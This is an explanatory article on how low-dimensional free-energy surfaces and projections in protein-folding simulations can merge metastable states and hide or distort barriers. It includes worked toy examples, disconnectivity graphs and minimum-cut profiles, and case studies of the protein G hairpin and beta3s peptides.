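# How low-dimensional free-energy surfaces hide states and barriers, and whether pictures of neural-network activations do the same

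## What a free-energy surface is and what projection removes from it

A free-energy surface shows how often a molecule takes each of its possible shapes. Its axes are one or two quantities that a researcher picks to describe the shape, such as how compact the molecule is. The surface is low where the molecule spends much of its time and high where it seldom goes. Chemists and biophysicists use these surfaces to study protein folding, crystallization, catalysis and binding between molecules. A protein in water has thousands of atomic coordinates, and a surface with two axes leaves out nearly all of them. If the axes are badly chosen, the surface can merge several separate states into one valley or make a high barrier between states look low.

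### From a trajectory to a surface

The data for a free-energy surface usually come from molecular dynamics, which computes the motion of every atom. The program calculates the force on each atom from the positions of the others, moves all the atoms for a very short time according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Kozlowski and Grubmüller (2023), in *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins*, simulated four small proteins at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. They used steps of four femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) and saved the coordinates every ten picoseconds, or once in 2,500 steps. Each saved set of coordinates is a configuration, and the configurations in time order form a trajectory. Their runs usually lasted one microsecond, which gives 100,000 configurations per trajectory.

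A molecule such as a protein fluctuates for a long time within one group of similar configurations, then crosses quickly to another. Each group is a metastable state, and the rarely visited region between two of them is a barrier. Simulating these crossings takes a lot of computation because the waits between them are long. According to Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, atomic-resolution simulations can cover ten to a hundred microseconds, while the molecular events they review take from a millisecond to nearly three hours.

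To draw a surface, the researcher first chooses a collective variable x, which can be any number that one can compute from a configuration. The radius of gyration, a measure of how far the atoms lie from the molecule's centre, is one. The fraction of native contacts is another: it gives the share of the folded structure's contacts that are present at the moment. Projection then discards everything except x. Many different configurations have the same x, and the probability P(x) is the sum of the probabilities of them all. The free energy is

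F(x) = −kT ln P(x),

where ln is the natural logarithm, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The product kT is roughly the energy that random thermal motion gives to any one part of the molecule, and it serves as the unit for barriers.

The formula inverts Boltzmann's law. At equilibrium, a single configuration with energy U has a probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), so −kT times the logarithm of that probability gives its energy, up to an additive constant. *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (Hénin, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2022) defines the free-energy surface by applying the same operation to a marginal probability, which is the probability left after summing over all the other variables. Only differences in F are meaningful. If one value of x occurs ten times less often than another, its free energy is higher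 by kT ln 10, or about 2.3 kT. A value of x can also have a low free energy because many configurations share it. Each loose shape of an unfolded protein is unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they can form a deep valley.

In practice, researchers calculate the free energy by counting snapshots of the molecule. Jacobs and Shakhnovich (2018, *Accurate protein-folding transition-path statistics from a simple free-energy landscape*) took snapshots of the protein ubiquitin one nanosecond apart, sorted them by number of native contacts into bins four contacts wide, and computed −kT times the logarithm of the number of snapshots in each bin.

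### Why a low barrier normally means fast exchange

A molecule that passes from one state to another has to go through the configurations in between. If it crosses often, it will often turn up there, and if it hardly ever turns up there, it cannot be crossing often. Transition state theory makes this into a formula for the rate,

rate = k₀ exp(−ΔF/kT),

in which ΔF is the height of the barrier above the starting valley and k₀ is the number of attempts per unit of time. Altis (2008), in *Modeling the Free Energy Landscape of Biomolecules*, a doctoral thesis on short peptides, estimates one attempt every 0.16 picoseconds at 300 kelvin. On that figure a barrier of 2.3 kT delays the molecule by about 1.6 picoseconds, a barrier of 10 kT by about 3.5 nanoseconds, and a barrier of 20 kT by about 80 microseconds, close to the limit of what a simulation can cover. Altis means the formula only as a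 rough guide, but the exponential is the important part. An error of 3 kT in a barrier puts the rate wrong by a factor of twenty.

The argument holds only if the configurations that share the value of x at the top of the barrier really lie between the two states. If some of them lie deep inside one state, the sum P(x) is too large there and the barrier comes out too low. Hénin and colleagues therefore warn that maxima of a free-energy surface may not be barriers to the motion.

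### Principal components and transition matrices

Researchers who do not want to choose a collective variable by intuition often derive one from the data with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA diagonalizes the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together over the trajectory. This gives perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures the variation along it, and the analyst keeps the few with the largest eigenvalues. A configuration's position along each direction is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Keeping every component would lose nothing, so any loss comes from the discarded ones. Because PCA ranks motions by size rather than slowness, a small, rare rearrangement that separates two metastable states can be among them. Free-energy surfaces on the first two components remain common. *An Integrative Computational Approach to Predict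 Viral Epitopes* (2026), for example, applies the formula above to a two-dimensional histogram of the trajectory.

A transition matrix describes how a molecule moves between states, not how often it occupies them. The analyst divides the configurations into numbered states, fixes a lag time τ, and counts how often a molecule in state i is in state j after a time τ. Dividing by the number of visits to i gives the entry T(i, j), the probability of that move. The diagonal entry T(i, i) is the probability that the molecule is in state i again after τ. A Markov state model adds the assumption that the next jump depends only on the present state, so that multiplying the matrix by itself predicts the populations at later times. The eigenvalues close to one correspond to the slowest processes and give their relaxation times, called implied timescales. Shuffling the frames of a trajectory would destroy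 the information in the transition matrix but leave F(x) unchanged, because a free-energy surface has no information about the order of the frames.

### Three maps small enough to check by hand

Altis illustrated projection with population maps on a three-by-three grid. The maps below use the same kind of grid with different counts. Each cell represents a group of configurations, and its number shows how often the molecule visits them. In the maps below, the molecule can step only between cells that share an edge. The horizontal position is the collective variable, so projection adds up each column. Sometimes this does no harm. Altis's maps allow diagonal steps, and one of them has populations of 4, 2 and 6 along the diagonal and nothing elsewhere, so the column totals are the same three numbers. Projection loses information when a column has more than one occupied cell.

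Suppose that all the visits fall in the left column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre row | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The molecule has two states, one at the top and one at the bottom, and to move between them it must pass through a cell that it visits a tenth as often as either state. The barrier is therefore kT ln 10, or about 2.3 kT. The projection puts all 21 visits at a single value of the coordinate, so it shows one state and no barrier. It would hide a barrier of any height. With a million visits to each outer cell for every one to the centre row, the barrier would be 13.8 kT, and the projected profile would still be a single well.

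In the next map the molecule has to take a winding path.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Centre row | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Column total | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The only route from the bottom left to the top right is through the centre cell, where the barrier is again ln 10 = 2.3 kT. The column totals of 10, 9 and 10 give a barrier of only ln(10/9), or 0.1 kT. The middle column's total is high because most of its visits are to the edges of the two states, and only one in nine is to the centre cell.

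To calculate how this affects the speed, suppose the molecule picks a direction at random at each step. It always moves into a cell with at least as many visits as its own, and it moves into a less visited cell with a probability equal to that cell's count divided by its own. (This is the Metropolis rule, which reproduces the counts in the long run.) The molecule enters the middle column from the left at the bottom cell. From there it is four times as likely to step back as to step up to the centre, and its chance of reaching the right column before returning to the left is one in ten. An observer who sees only the columns and assumes memoryless jumps between them would estimate that chance as one in two, because over the whole trajectory the molecule leaves the middle column equally often on either side. That observer would expect five times as many crossings as occur.

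The column number is not enough to predict where the molecule goes next, because that also depends on which side it came from. Weare and Dinner note that projected dynamics have this kind of memory in general. *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* (Sartore, Teichmann and Stock, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a chain of four states is merged into two. When the high barriers lie inside the merged states and the low one lies between them, simply counting transitions gives a slowest relaxation time that is 87% too short. Frenkel's *Simulations* (2012) illustrates the limiting case with a particle in a rectangular box, where an infinitely thin, impenetrable wall runs obliquely across the box. Every horizontal position has the same total probability, so the profile is flat, yet no path connects the two ends of the box.

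Projection can also raise a barrier. Here two broad states connect through a narrow gate.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Centre row | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Bottom row | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Column total | 30 | 5 | 30 |

The molecule climbs along the centre row from a cell with 10 visits to one with 5, a barrier of ln 2 = 0.7 kT. The column totals give a barrier of ln 6 = 1.8 kT. At least part of the difference is real, because the higher figure also includes the difficulty of finding this path. The molecule can use the gate only from the centre row. It spends only a third of its left-side time in that row, which slows its crossing however gentle the slope is. *From Free-Energy Profiles to Activation Free Energies* (Dietschreit, Diestler and colleagues, 2022) derives a rate formula that divides the probability density on the surface between the two states by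 the total probability of the starting state, then multiplies by a factor for the speed of crossing. In the gate map, the first two quantities are the column totals, 5 and 30. Under the Metropolis rule, the projected columns also give the correct number of crossings.

The formula of Dietschreit and colleagues does not apply to the winding map, because it requires a variable that distinguishes the two states. The map's middle column contains part of both states, so it is not a dividing surface.

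Projection can change the order of the states as well as the heights of the barriers between them. Altis sketches a two-dimensional surface with six valleys, each at a different value of the horizontal coordinate, so a one-dimensional profile along that coordinate keeps all six at the correct depths. But two valleys that connect only through a third on the surface become neighbours in the profile.

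### Barrier heights and the choice of coordinate

A free-energy barrier can change even when projection merges nothing. Frenkel replaces a coordinate Q by another, Q′, that is a function of Q alone, so that each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. Stretching an axis spreads the same probability over a longer interval, and the free energy changes accordingly:

F′(Q′) = F(Q) − kT ln |dQ/dQ′|.

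If Q′ is a linear function of Q, the extra term is a constant and leaves the barrier height unchanged. A suitable nonlinear function removes the barrier from the profile altogether, but the crossing rate cannot depend on the choice of coordinate. Frenkel checks this for a flat-topped barrier of height ε and width W, which particles with diffusion constant D cross at a rate proportional to (D/W) exp(−ε/kT). In the new coordinate the barrier has height zero, but its width is multiplied by exp(−ε/kT) and the diffusion constant by the square of that factor, so the rate is the same. The profile alone therefore does not determine the rate, which also depends on how fast the molecule moves along the coordinate at each point.

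This partly explains why barriers change height from one plot to the next. Relabelling is the milder problem because a correct diffusion constant compensates for it, whereas no diffusion constant can recover two separate states that fall in the same column. *On the Convergence of Metadynamics with Gaussian Hills* (2026) states that free-energy differences and barriers can be read off a profile only if the collective variable distinguishes the metastable states and resolves the transition region between them. The first map above fails to distinguish the states, and the winding map fails to resolve the transition region. Gökdemir and Rydzewski (2024), in *Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques*, add that motion along the variable should consist mainly of the slow transitions, with negligible fast motion, and should preferably be memoryless.

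These requirements are hard to meet with only one or two numbers. Jacobs and Shakhnovich think any one-dimensional projection "almost invariably" hides some of the intermediate barriers on the way to the folded state. How much that matters depends on the question. A profile that blurs a short-lived intermediate state may still put the main barrier in the right place.

### Projection error and sampling error

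The counts in the three maps are exact by construction. A simulation a thousand times as long would multiply every count by a thousand but leave the ratios unchanged, so the column totals would be just as misleading. This projection error remains even with infinite data. Sampling error comes from a trajectory that is too short, and a long enough trajectory removes it. In a short trajectory, the molecule may never reach some of its states, or may cross a barrier only two or three times, so that the estimated rate depends largely on chance.

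Kozlowski and Grubmüller measured how large sampling error can be. They ran 288 one-microsecond simulations of each of four proteins and built more than 100,000 Markov state models from different portions of the data. On average, limited sampling caused about five times as much uncertainty in the slowest relaxation time as any other source they ranked. For the larger proteins, the uncertainty at first grew with the amount of simulation data because different sets of runs had reached different states. It fell only once each set had reached most of them. Their ranking is based on how much the models differ from one another, so it doesn't account for any bias that all the models share.

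For the same reason, ordinary error bars don't capture projection error. In *Efficient maximum likelihood parameterization of continuous-time Markov processes* (2015), the relaxation times of a protein model changed with the lag time by much more than their error bars, which suggests that the memoryless approximation caused more error than the shortage of data. Repeating the simulation would not have exposed this error. Detecting it requires information that the projection dropped, such as another coordinate or the order of the frames in time. In *Analysis of the Free-Energy Surface of Proteins from Reversible Folding Simulations* (2009), Allen, Krivov and Paci could accurately sample a protein model's transitions but still found its free-energy surface hard to represent.

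When data are limited, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Finer states merge fewer distinct configurations, but they spread the same visits over more states. *Perspective* (2014), a review of Markov models for biomolecules, reports that a model with few states systematically underestimates the relaxation times, and that statistical uncertainty grows with many states.

A poor collective variable can also cause a shortage of data. Because barriers trap ordinary simulations, researchers often add an artificial force that pushes the molecule along a collective variable, then correct the statistics for its effect. If the variable does not separate two states, as in the left column of the first map, pushing along it does not help the molecule cross the barrier between them. A good variable would solve the problem, but learning one from data requires a simulation that has already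 visited all the states. Gökdemir and Rydzewski call this the "chicken-and-egg" problem.

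## The protein G hairpin: many unfolded states behind a smooth surface

One way around this problem is to do without a collective variable. In *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, Krivov and Karplus (2004) mapped the states of a small peptide directly from its trajectory, then projected the same data for comparison. The peptide is a fragment of protein G, which streptococcal bacteria produce. Its 16 residues (amino-acid units) fold into a β-hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself and hydrogen bonds hold the two strands side by side. Many groups had already simulated it as a model of how proteins fold.

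Most descriptions of folding at the time used one or two axes. Dinner, Lazaridis and Karplus drew such surfaces for the hairpin in 1999. Another simulation from that year used the number of hydrogen bonds and the radius of the hydrophobic core, the cluster of water-avoiding side chains in the folded hairpin, as its axes. The surfaces were simple, and accounts of the folding were correspondingly short. Zagrovic, Sorin and Pande (2001), in *b-Hairpin Folding Simulations in Atomistic Detail Using an Implicit Solvent Model*, simulated the hairpin on thousands of processors for a total of about 38 microseconds and saw it fold eight times, about once every five microseconds. The extended chain first relaxed into an unfolded state with temporary hydrogen bonds. Contacts between hydrophobic residues then stabilized a bent intermediate, and finally the hairpin formed. They also reported traps with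 partly helical shapes, which are not part of that series of steps.

Krivov and Karplus found that the denatured (unfolded) state consisted of several basins, all of low free energy. When they projected their data, they got a surface as simple as the earlier ones. Their simulation therefore agreed with the older work, and the basins disappeared only in the projection.

### Basins that merge as the energy rises

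Krivov and Karplus drew the unprojected surface as a disconnectivity graph, a tree that shows which states are connected below each energy level. *The topology of multidimensional potential energy surfaces* (Becker and Karplus, 1997) had introduced these graphs for potential energy, the energy of a single configuration. Becker and Karplus take a configuration and move its atoms downhill in energy until it reaches a local minimum. Grouping configurations by the minimum they reach divides the whole configuration space into basins, using all the coordinates.

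A list of basins doesn't show the barriers between them. Becker and Karplus therefore fix an energy level and merge all the basins that the molecule can move between without rising above it. At a low level nearly every basin is separate, and as the level rises they merge until only one is left. In the drawing, each minimum is the bottom end of a vertical line, and two lines join at the level where their basins merge. The vertical axis is energy, while the left-to-right order of the lines has no physical meaning and is chosen for legibility.

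Becker and Karplus used a short alanine peptide as their example, just long enough to form one full turn of a helix. Its graph was funnel-shaped overall, but a state still trapped the peptide on the way down. They also compared the graph with the distances between minima, measured by the twist angles of the chain. The two mostly agreed, but some minima with similar angles were poorly connected. Any map that puts similar shapes next to each other can therefore mislead by placing poorly connected minima side by side.

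At room temperature a basin's population depends on its width as well as its depth, so the graph needs free energies. Evans and Wales (2003), in *Free energy landscapes of model peptides and proteins*, estimated them for a similar alanine peptide from the energy of each minimum and the frequencies at which the molecule vibrates around it. The lowest state was a helical turn by potential energy but an extended strand by free energy at 298 kelvin, because the extended chain is floppier and has more configurations. The calculation required a catalogue of 1,740 minima and 10,000 transition states, the passes between them. The number of minima grows roughly exponentially with the size of the molecule, so no catalogue can be complete for larger systems.

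### Barriers as minimum cuts

An analyst can also build the graph from a trajectory, without such a catalogue. The trajectory must be long enough for the peptide to fold and unfold repeatedly, so that the time the peptide spends in each state reflects equilibrium. The analyst groups similar snapshots, and each group becomes a node in a transition network. Each node's free energy follows from its number of visits, as it does for a bin on a surface. Each link records how many times the trajectory moves between its two nodes from one snapshot to the next. At equilibrium the counts in the two directions are equal, apart from sampling noise.

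The barrier between two nodes is calculated from the minimum cut that separates them. A cut divides all the nodes into two sets, with one of the pair in each, and its size is the sum of the counts on the links between the sets. Every trip from one node to the other has to cross every such cut, so the smallest one marks the bottleneck. The free energy of the barrier is −kT times the logarithm of the minimum cut's size.

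In this invented network of four nodes, A is the complete hairpin, B is a hairpin with loose ends, and C and D are two unfolded shapes. Each entry is the number of crossings in one direction.

| | A | B | C | D | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 4 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 60 | – | 2 | 3 | 300 |
| C | 4 | 2 | – | 50 | 450 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 50 | – | 600 |

Four different cuts separate A from D. Isolating A cuts links with 60 + 4 = 64 crossings. Isolating D cuts 3 + 50 = 53. Grouping A with C cuts 60 + 2 + 50 = 112. Grouping A with B cuts only 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so this is the minimum cut. The barrier is ln(900/9) = 4.6 kT above A and ln(600/9) = 4.2 kT above D, although the molecule never jumps directly between A and D.

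The same procedure gives a minimum cut of 64 between A and B and 53 between C and D. The other four pairs all have a minimum cut of 9. In the disconnectivity graph, A and B join at 2.6 kT, C and D at 2.8 kT, and the two branches at 4.6 kT, all measured from the bottom of A. The six pairs therefore have only three different minimum cuts. In general, n nodes have at most n − 1 different values, which keeps the calculation manageable for large networks.

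These heights depend on how often the simulation saves a snapshot, because a shorter interval means more visits for the same number of crossings. Converting to rates per second corrects for this, which shifts all the barriers by the same amount and leaves the branching of the tree unchanged.

Projecting the network onto the number of native contacts puts C and D in a single bin with 1,050 visits, because both have few native contacts. The 2.4 kT barrier that a molecule in D must climb to reach C is still present on the graph but doesn't appear in the projected profile.

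A different axis may separate states that the first one merges. Evans and Wales also studied a simplified protein, a chain of 46 beads, at the midpoint temperature of its folding transition. The distribution of its radius of gyration had one peak, but the distribution of structural similarity to the lowest-energy shape, computed from the same minima, had two. Their graph also showed two main states, with 60% and 25% of the population in its two lowest groups of minima. Both states are compact, so the radius of gyration, which measures compactness, cannot distinguish them.

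### Why the folding was still exponential

The protein G hairpin folded with exponential kinetics in the simulation despite its many unfolded basins, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining unfolded molecules folded in every short interval. One would expect this from a single unfolded state behind a single barrier, and researchers often take it as a sign that a protein has only two states.

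The invented network gives the same result with two unfolded states. If a molecule counts as folded once it reaches A or B, it folds from C 6 times in 450 visits, or once in 75 snapshots, and from D only 3 times in 600, or once in 200. The average folding time is still nearly the same, 115 snapshots from C and 120 from D, because a molecule in either state is much more likely to move to the other unfolded state than to fold, so it usually visits both several times first. After the first few snapshots, the unfolded population decays as a single exponential with a time constant of about 118 snapshots, and no measurement of that decay would reveal that there are two unfolded states.

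If C and D exchanged one-fiftieth as often, the average folding times would be 89 and 172 snapshots, and the decay would have two components. The kinetics therefore depend on whether the unfolded basins exchange faster than they fold, not on how many there are. Even basins that never exchange would give a single exponential if they all folded at the same rate. Allen and colleagues found the same combination of exponential kinetics and hidden states in their model of the lambda repressor, a larger protein.

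Later simulations of the protein G hairpin showed more complex kinetics. Razavi and Voelz (2015) analysed simulations of this hairpin and three related ones that totalled 9.4 milliseconds and included every water molecule. Their Markov state models agreed with measured structures and folding rates, but predicted several relaxation times, which they attributed to specific misfolded traps. This need not contradict the 2004 result, because a trap that catches few molecules adds only a small second component to the decay, which is easy to miss in a shorter simulation. Both studies found that the unfolded state has more structure than a featureless coil.

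Experiments can also make a complicated peptide look simple. *Heterogeneous Folding of the trpzip Hairpin* reports that for another hairpin, trpzip2, several kinds of spectroscopy all gave a single melting temperature in a high concentration of denaturant, a chemical that unfolds proteins. A two-state molecule would behave the same way. But under the best conditions for folding, 12 measured and computed quantities gave three clusters of melting temperatures between 15 and 160 °C. The paper proposes a rough free-energy landscape in the unfolded state as the explanation. These results are melting curves, not folding times, but they are also a reason to be cautious about inferring two states from one simple signal.

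One can test the two-state description directly with enough simulation data. *Simple few-state models reveal hidden complexity in protein folding* (2012) does this with 14 large sets of simulations and predicts departures from two-state behaviour that experiments should be able to detect.

### The dispute over the funnel

Krivov and Karplus concluded that the hairpin's hidden complexity was a reason to revisit the standard funnel picture of protein folding. That picture was an answer to Levinthal's paradox: a protein has so many possible shapes that a random search for the folded one would take impossibly long. In a funnel, energy tends to fall as the chain becomes more like its folded structure, so the chain drifts towards that structure from almost any starting point. Karplus had helped to popularize the idea. In *The Levinthal paradox* (1997), he described a bias towards the native (folded)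 state over much of the energy surface and argued that it makes a specific folding pathway unnecessary.

In the hairpin's graph, a chain in one of the low unfolded basins has to climb out before it can fold, and it may pass through other basins that are no closer to the hairpin. Drawings of the folding funnel usually show the unfolded state differently, as a wide rim from which every path leads down.

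*Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes* (Wesołowski, 2026) defends the idea of the funnel. The review accepts that a projection onto a few coordinates can make states on opposite sides of a high barrier look identical, but argues that simplified protein models succeed because they keep the funnels, barriers and competing basins when they leave out detail. It uses the disconnectivity graph to define a funnel as a set of minima that join one another below the level where their branch joins the rest of the tree, so a funnel can contain any number of basins.

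Funnel theorists also use these graphs. Peter Wolynes, who helped originate the funnel picture, co-wrote *The Energy Landscape, Folding Pathways and the Kinetics of a Knotted Protein* (2010) with Prentiss and Wales. Their graph draws on a database of 212,054 minima.

The defence works for the general bias towards the folded state. Karplus claimed that bias only for "much of" the surface, so there can still be basins along the way, and a chain that moves quickly among its unfolded basins can still fold at a steady rate. The defence works less well for pictures with one or two axes, because Wesołowski's argument mainly concerns models that replace groups of atoms with single particles, and those models still have many coordinates. Reducing the hairpin's landscape to a simple surface hid its competing basins.

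### How the grouping of snapshots changes the graph

Researchers still use disconnectivity graphs, now mostly built by software from ordinary simulations. In *Energy Landscape and Kinetic Analysis of Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, Schäffler, Wales and Strodel (2025) give a complete procedure and apply it to amyloid-β, the 42-residue peptide that forms deposits in Alzheimer's disease. They choose six atoms along the chain and calculate the reciprocals of each one's distances to the peptide's other atoms. They summarize each atom's set of reciprocals by its mean, spread and asymmetry, so each snapshot becomes a list of 18 numbers. They then group snapshots with similar lists into states.

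The free energy of a state comes from its number of visits, as before. To find the height of a barrier, Schäffler and colleagues count how often the peptide jumps between two states and use the rate formula of transition state theory to calculate the height that would give this rate. At their temperature of 310 kelvin, one jump per nanosecond corresponds to a barrier of 8.8 kT. They average the values for the two directions, which would be equal if the data were unlimited.

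The graphs show that the peptide's most stable state depends on its surroundings. Alone in salt water, amyloid-β is most stable in a disordered state, and a hairpin labeled B lies 3.6 kT higher. Near a chain of chondroitin sulfate, a sugar found in tissue, the most stable state is a compact hairpin, and the disordered state lies 5.9 kT higher. There, the peptide typically takes 32 nanoseconds to go from the disordered state to B and 2,800 nanoseconds to return. The second figure is less certain because the whole simulation lasted six microseconds, only about twice as long.

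The 18 numbers are themselves a projection, although Schäffler and colleagues describe the graph as including all degrees of freedom. Their description is true of the drawing, which has no collective variable as an axis. But the numbers leave out the position of the sugar chain, for example, so a given peptide shape counts as the same state whether or not the sugar is touching it. Using 18 numbers loses much less information than using two, and the researchers report that the landscape changes little when they choose different atoms. They are more cautious about the cutoff for how similar two snapshots must be to share a state. The best value may differ between molecules, and simulations can be compared only if they all use the same value.

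The cutoff affects barriers as well as states. Schäffler and colleagues join two states at the highest point of the easiest single path between them, whereas a minimum cut adds up all the parallel paths. In the four-node network, the easiest path from A to D runs through C, and its narrowest link has 4 crossings. This puts the barrier 5.4 kT above A, while the minimum cut puts it at 4.6 kT. The difference between the two methods grows when states are divided more finely. If the analyst splits two neighbouring states into equal halves, the crossings between them may spread over four links. Each half then has half the visits, but each link has only a quarter of the crossings, so the barrier on any one link rises by kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT, even though the molecule moves in the same way.

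Evans and Wales deliberately regrouped the minima of their alanine peptide, merging any two that a chain of passes connected at more than 100 million jumps per second in both directions. The lowest group then contained 228 minima and 94.6% of the population, including both the helical turn and the extended strand, which had been separate on the detailed graph. They chose this threshold only to illustrate the method, because the peptide's relaxation times showed no clear gap to suggest a natural one. Whether the helix and the strand count as one state or two therefore depends on the rate above which minima are merged.

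Wesołowski describes a program called MDDG that produces a second graph of amyloid-β. MDDG follows the potential energy along a single trajectory, smooths out the fast vibrations and treats the remaining dips as minima. For the peptide alone in salt water, it gives many disordered minima of similar energy with high barriers between them. Wesołowski considers these barriers too high, because the snapshots were ten picoseconds apart and the peptide could pass through an intermediate shape between them. The graph that Schäffler and colleagues show for the same peptide has one main funnel. Part of this difference is expected, since MDDG's graph plots potential energy and theirs plots free energy, but a reader's idea of how rugged the landscape is would still depend on which graph they saw.

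Grouping can even hide barriers within the folded state. In *Protein dynamics investigated by inherent structure analysis*, Rao and Karplus (2010) simulated a ten-residue hairpin that stayed folded for 30 nanoseconds at room temperature. They moved each snapshot downhill to its nearest energy minimum, called its inherent structure, and used these minima as the nodes of the network. This removes the thermal vibration that makes two snapshots of the same state look different. A one-dimensional profile built from minimum cuts then showed several valleys with barriers of up to 3 kilocalories per mole, about 5 kT, and the network had several pathways between them. By the rough rate formula of the previous section, a molecule crosses a 5 kT barrier about every 25 picoseconds, so 30 nanoseconds is long enough to observe crossings. When Rao and Karplus instead grouped the raw snapshots by the average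 distance between corresponding atoms, as many studies do, the profile no longer showed the valleys and pathways.

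## A three-stranded peptide: one-dimensional profiles that keep the barriers

Disconnectivity graphs avoid merging states by using no collective variable. But for beta3s, another small peptide, a single axis was enough to separate the main states and preserve the barriers between them. That axis had to come from the transitions the peptide makes, because familiar measures of its shape, such as the number of native contacts, merge some of its states.

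Beta3s is a designed chain of 20 residues that folds in water into a sheet of three strands, in effect two hairpins that share the middle strand. In *The protein folding network*, Rao and Caflisch (2004) analysed four simulations of it at 330 kelvin, where it is folded about half the time. In 12.6 microseconds it folded 72 times and unfolded 73 times. The simulations replaced the water molecules with their average effect. Without collisions with water, the chain moved much faster than it really would, folding in 83 nanoseconds on average, compared with roughly ten microseconds in experiments.

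### What a low count of native contacts can mean

Rao and Caflisch turned the simulations into a transition network. To avoid choosing a cutoff for how similar two snapshots must be to share a node, they described each snapshot by a string of letters, giving each residue one of eight letters for its local structure, such as strand, turn or helix. The two end residues always count as unstructured, so 18 letters can vary, which allows about 10¹⁶ strings. After dropping the start of each run, they had 500,000 snapshots, 20 picoseconds apart. Only the 1,287 strings that occurred at least 20 times became nodes. Two nodes are linked if the peptide went from one to the other between consecutive snapshots or passed only through rarer strings in between.

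Most nodes have few links, but a few hubs have very many. The number of nodes with k links falls off roughly as 1/k², as it does in the World Wide Web. The hubs are also the most visited nodes, and the largest belong to the folded state. But hubs alone don't indicate folding. Rao and Caflisch also simulated a peptide with the same residues in random order, which has no preferred fold, and its network followed the same law. It lacked only the arrangement around the folded state of beta3s, where small, tightly linked groups of nodes join into larger, looser ones.

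The denatured state contains very different structures. Some are mostly helical. They have a high energy, but their ends are loose, so each string covers many configurations. In others, which Rao and Caflisch call a curl-like trap, the chain is tightly packed and hardly moves, and its energy is about as low as that of the folded sheet. The two kinds have similar free energies because the helices' many configurations offset their higher energy. Their main strings lie 3.1 to 3.8 kilocalories per mole (about 5 to 6 kT) above the most visited folded string. Both kinds have few native contacts, so a profile along the fraction of native contacts puts them in the same place. Rao and Caflisch expect the radius of gyration to separate them even less well.

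The number of native contacts is also a poor predictor of whether a half-folded peptide will go on to fold. Rao and Caflisch started 100 short simulations from each of 21 nodes and recorded how often the peptide folded before it unfolded completely. This share is the node's folding probability, also called the committor. Three of the nodes have the same average fraction of native contacts, 0.44, but their folding probabilities are 0.09, 0.33 and 0.65. The correlation between the two quantities is about 0.7 over all 21 nodes in their table, although Rao and Caflisch conclude that they are uncorrelated. The number of native contacts therefore helps predict folding, but not well enough to locate the top of the barrier.

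Adding a second axis separates some of the states that a single axis merges. *Probing the folding of mini-protein Beta3s by two-dimensional infrared spectroscopy* presents a surface with the native contacts of the two hairpins on separate axes, and places five kinds of structure in its valleys, including the folded sheet, the curl and a helix. The placement relied on earlier studies of the peptide, because the surface alone does not show what each valley contains.

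### Putting a network on a line

A minimum cut gives the barrier between two chosen nodes. Krivov and Karplus (2006), in *One-Dimensional Free-Energy Profiles of Complex Systems*, extended this to a whole profile between two end points. They fix the share of the population on the starting side and find the cut with the fewest crossings among all cuts that give that share. Repeating this for other shares produces a one-dimensional profile whose horizontal axis is the share on the starting side.

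The search often succeeds for only a few points, so Krivov and Karplus also give an approximate method that fills in the rest. It orders the nodes by folding probability and cuts the network at each position in that order.

The four-node network of the protein G section is small enough to do this by hand. A was the complete hairpin, B a hairpin with loose ends, and C and D two unfolded shapes. The folding probability is the chance of reaching A before D, so it is 1 for A and 0 for D. Of the 65 moves out of B, 60 lead to A, 2 to C and 3 to D. Of the 56 moves out of C, 4 lead to A, 2 to B and 50 to D. B's folding probability is the average over its moves, (60 × 1 + 2 × C's probability + 3 × 0)/65, and C has a similar equation. Solving the two together gives 0.93 for B and 0.10 for C, so the order along the line is A, B, C, D.

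| Position of the cut | Share of visits on A's side | Crossings each way | Height above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | 40% | 64 | 2.6 kT |
| Between B and C | 53% | 9 | 4.6 kT |
| Between C and D | 73% | 53 | 2.8 kT |

These are the same three barriers as in the disconnectivity graph. The profile has only one dimension, but it still shows the 2.4 kT barrier from D to C, which the profile along native contacts hides.

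Every point on an axis cuts the configurations into two sets, and the peptide crosses this cut at least as often as it crosses the minimum cut for the same share of the population. A badly chosen axis can therefore make the cut profile too low but never too high, apart from sampling error, so axes can be compared without knowing the correct profile. Banushkina and Krivov (2015), whose paper *Fep1d* describes a program that computes these profiles, prefer the axis with the higher profile once both are on a comparable scale. In *Is Protein Folding Sub-Diffusive?*, Krivov (2010) found that motion along a higher profile is also closer to ordinary diffusion.

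### Beta3s along one axis

In *One-dimensional barrier-preserving free-energy projections of a beta-sheet miniprotein*, Krivov, Muff and colleagues (2008) applied the method to 20 microseconds of equilibrium simulation of beta3s. They built one profile with the folding probability as the axis and another with the average time the peptide takes to reach the folded state. The results were similar, which suggests that they don't depend on one particular definition of progress.

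Both profiles show the folded state and the most populated basins of the denatured state without overlap. Near the melting temperature, a basin of fluctuating helices holds about 11% of the population. About 33% is in what Krivov and colleagues call the entropic state, a mixture of so many different structures that its free energy is low. There are also low-energy traps in which only one of the two hairpins has formed.

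This changed the account of how beta3s folds. Rao and Caflisch had described two average pathways, one in which the hairpin at the start of the chain forms first and a more common one in which the hairpin at the end does. Krivov and colleagues found that chains in the one-hairpin traps, like those in the helical basin, reach the folded state through the entropic state. A trapped chain apparently has to loosen before it can fold, even if it already has one complete hairpin and seems halfway there. On an axis of native contacts, this loosening would look like a step backwards.

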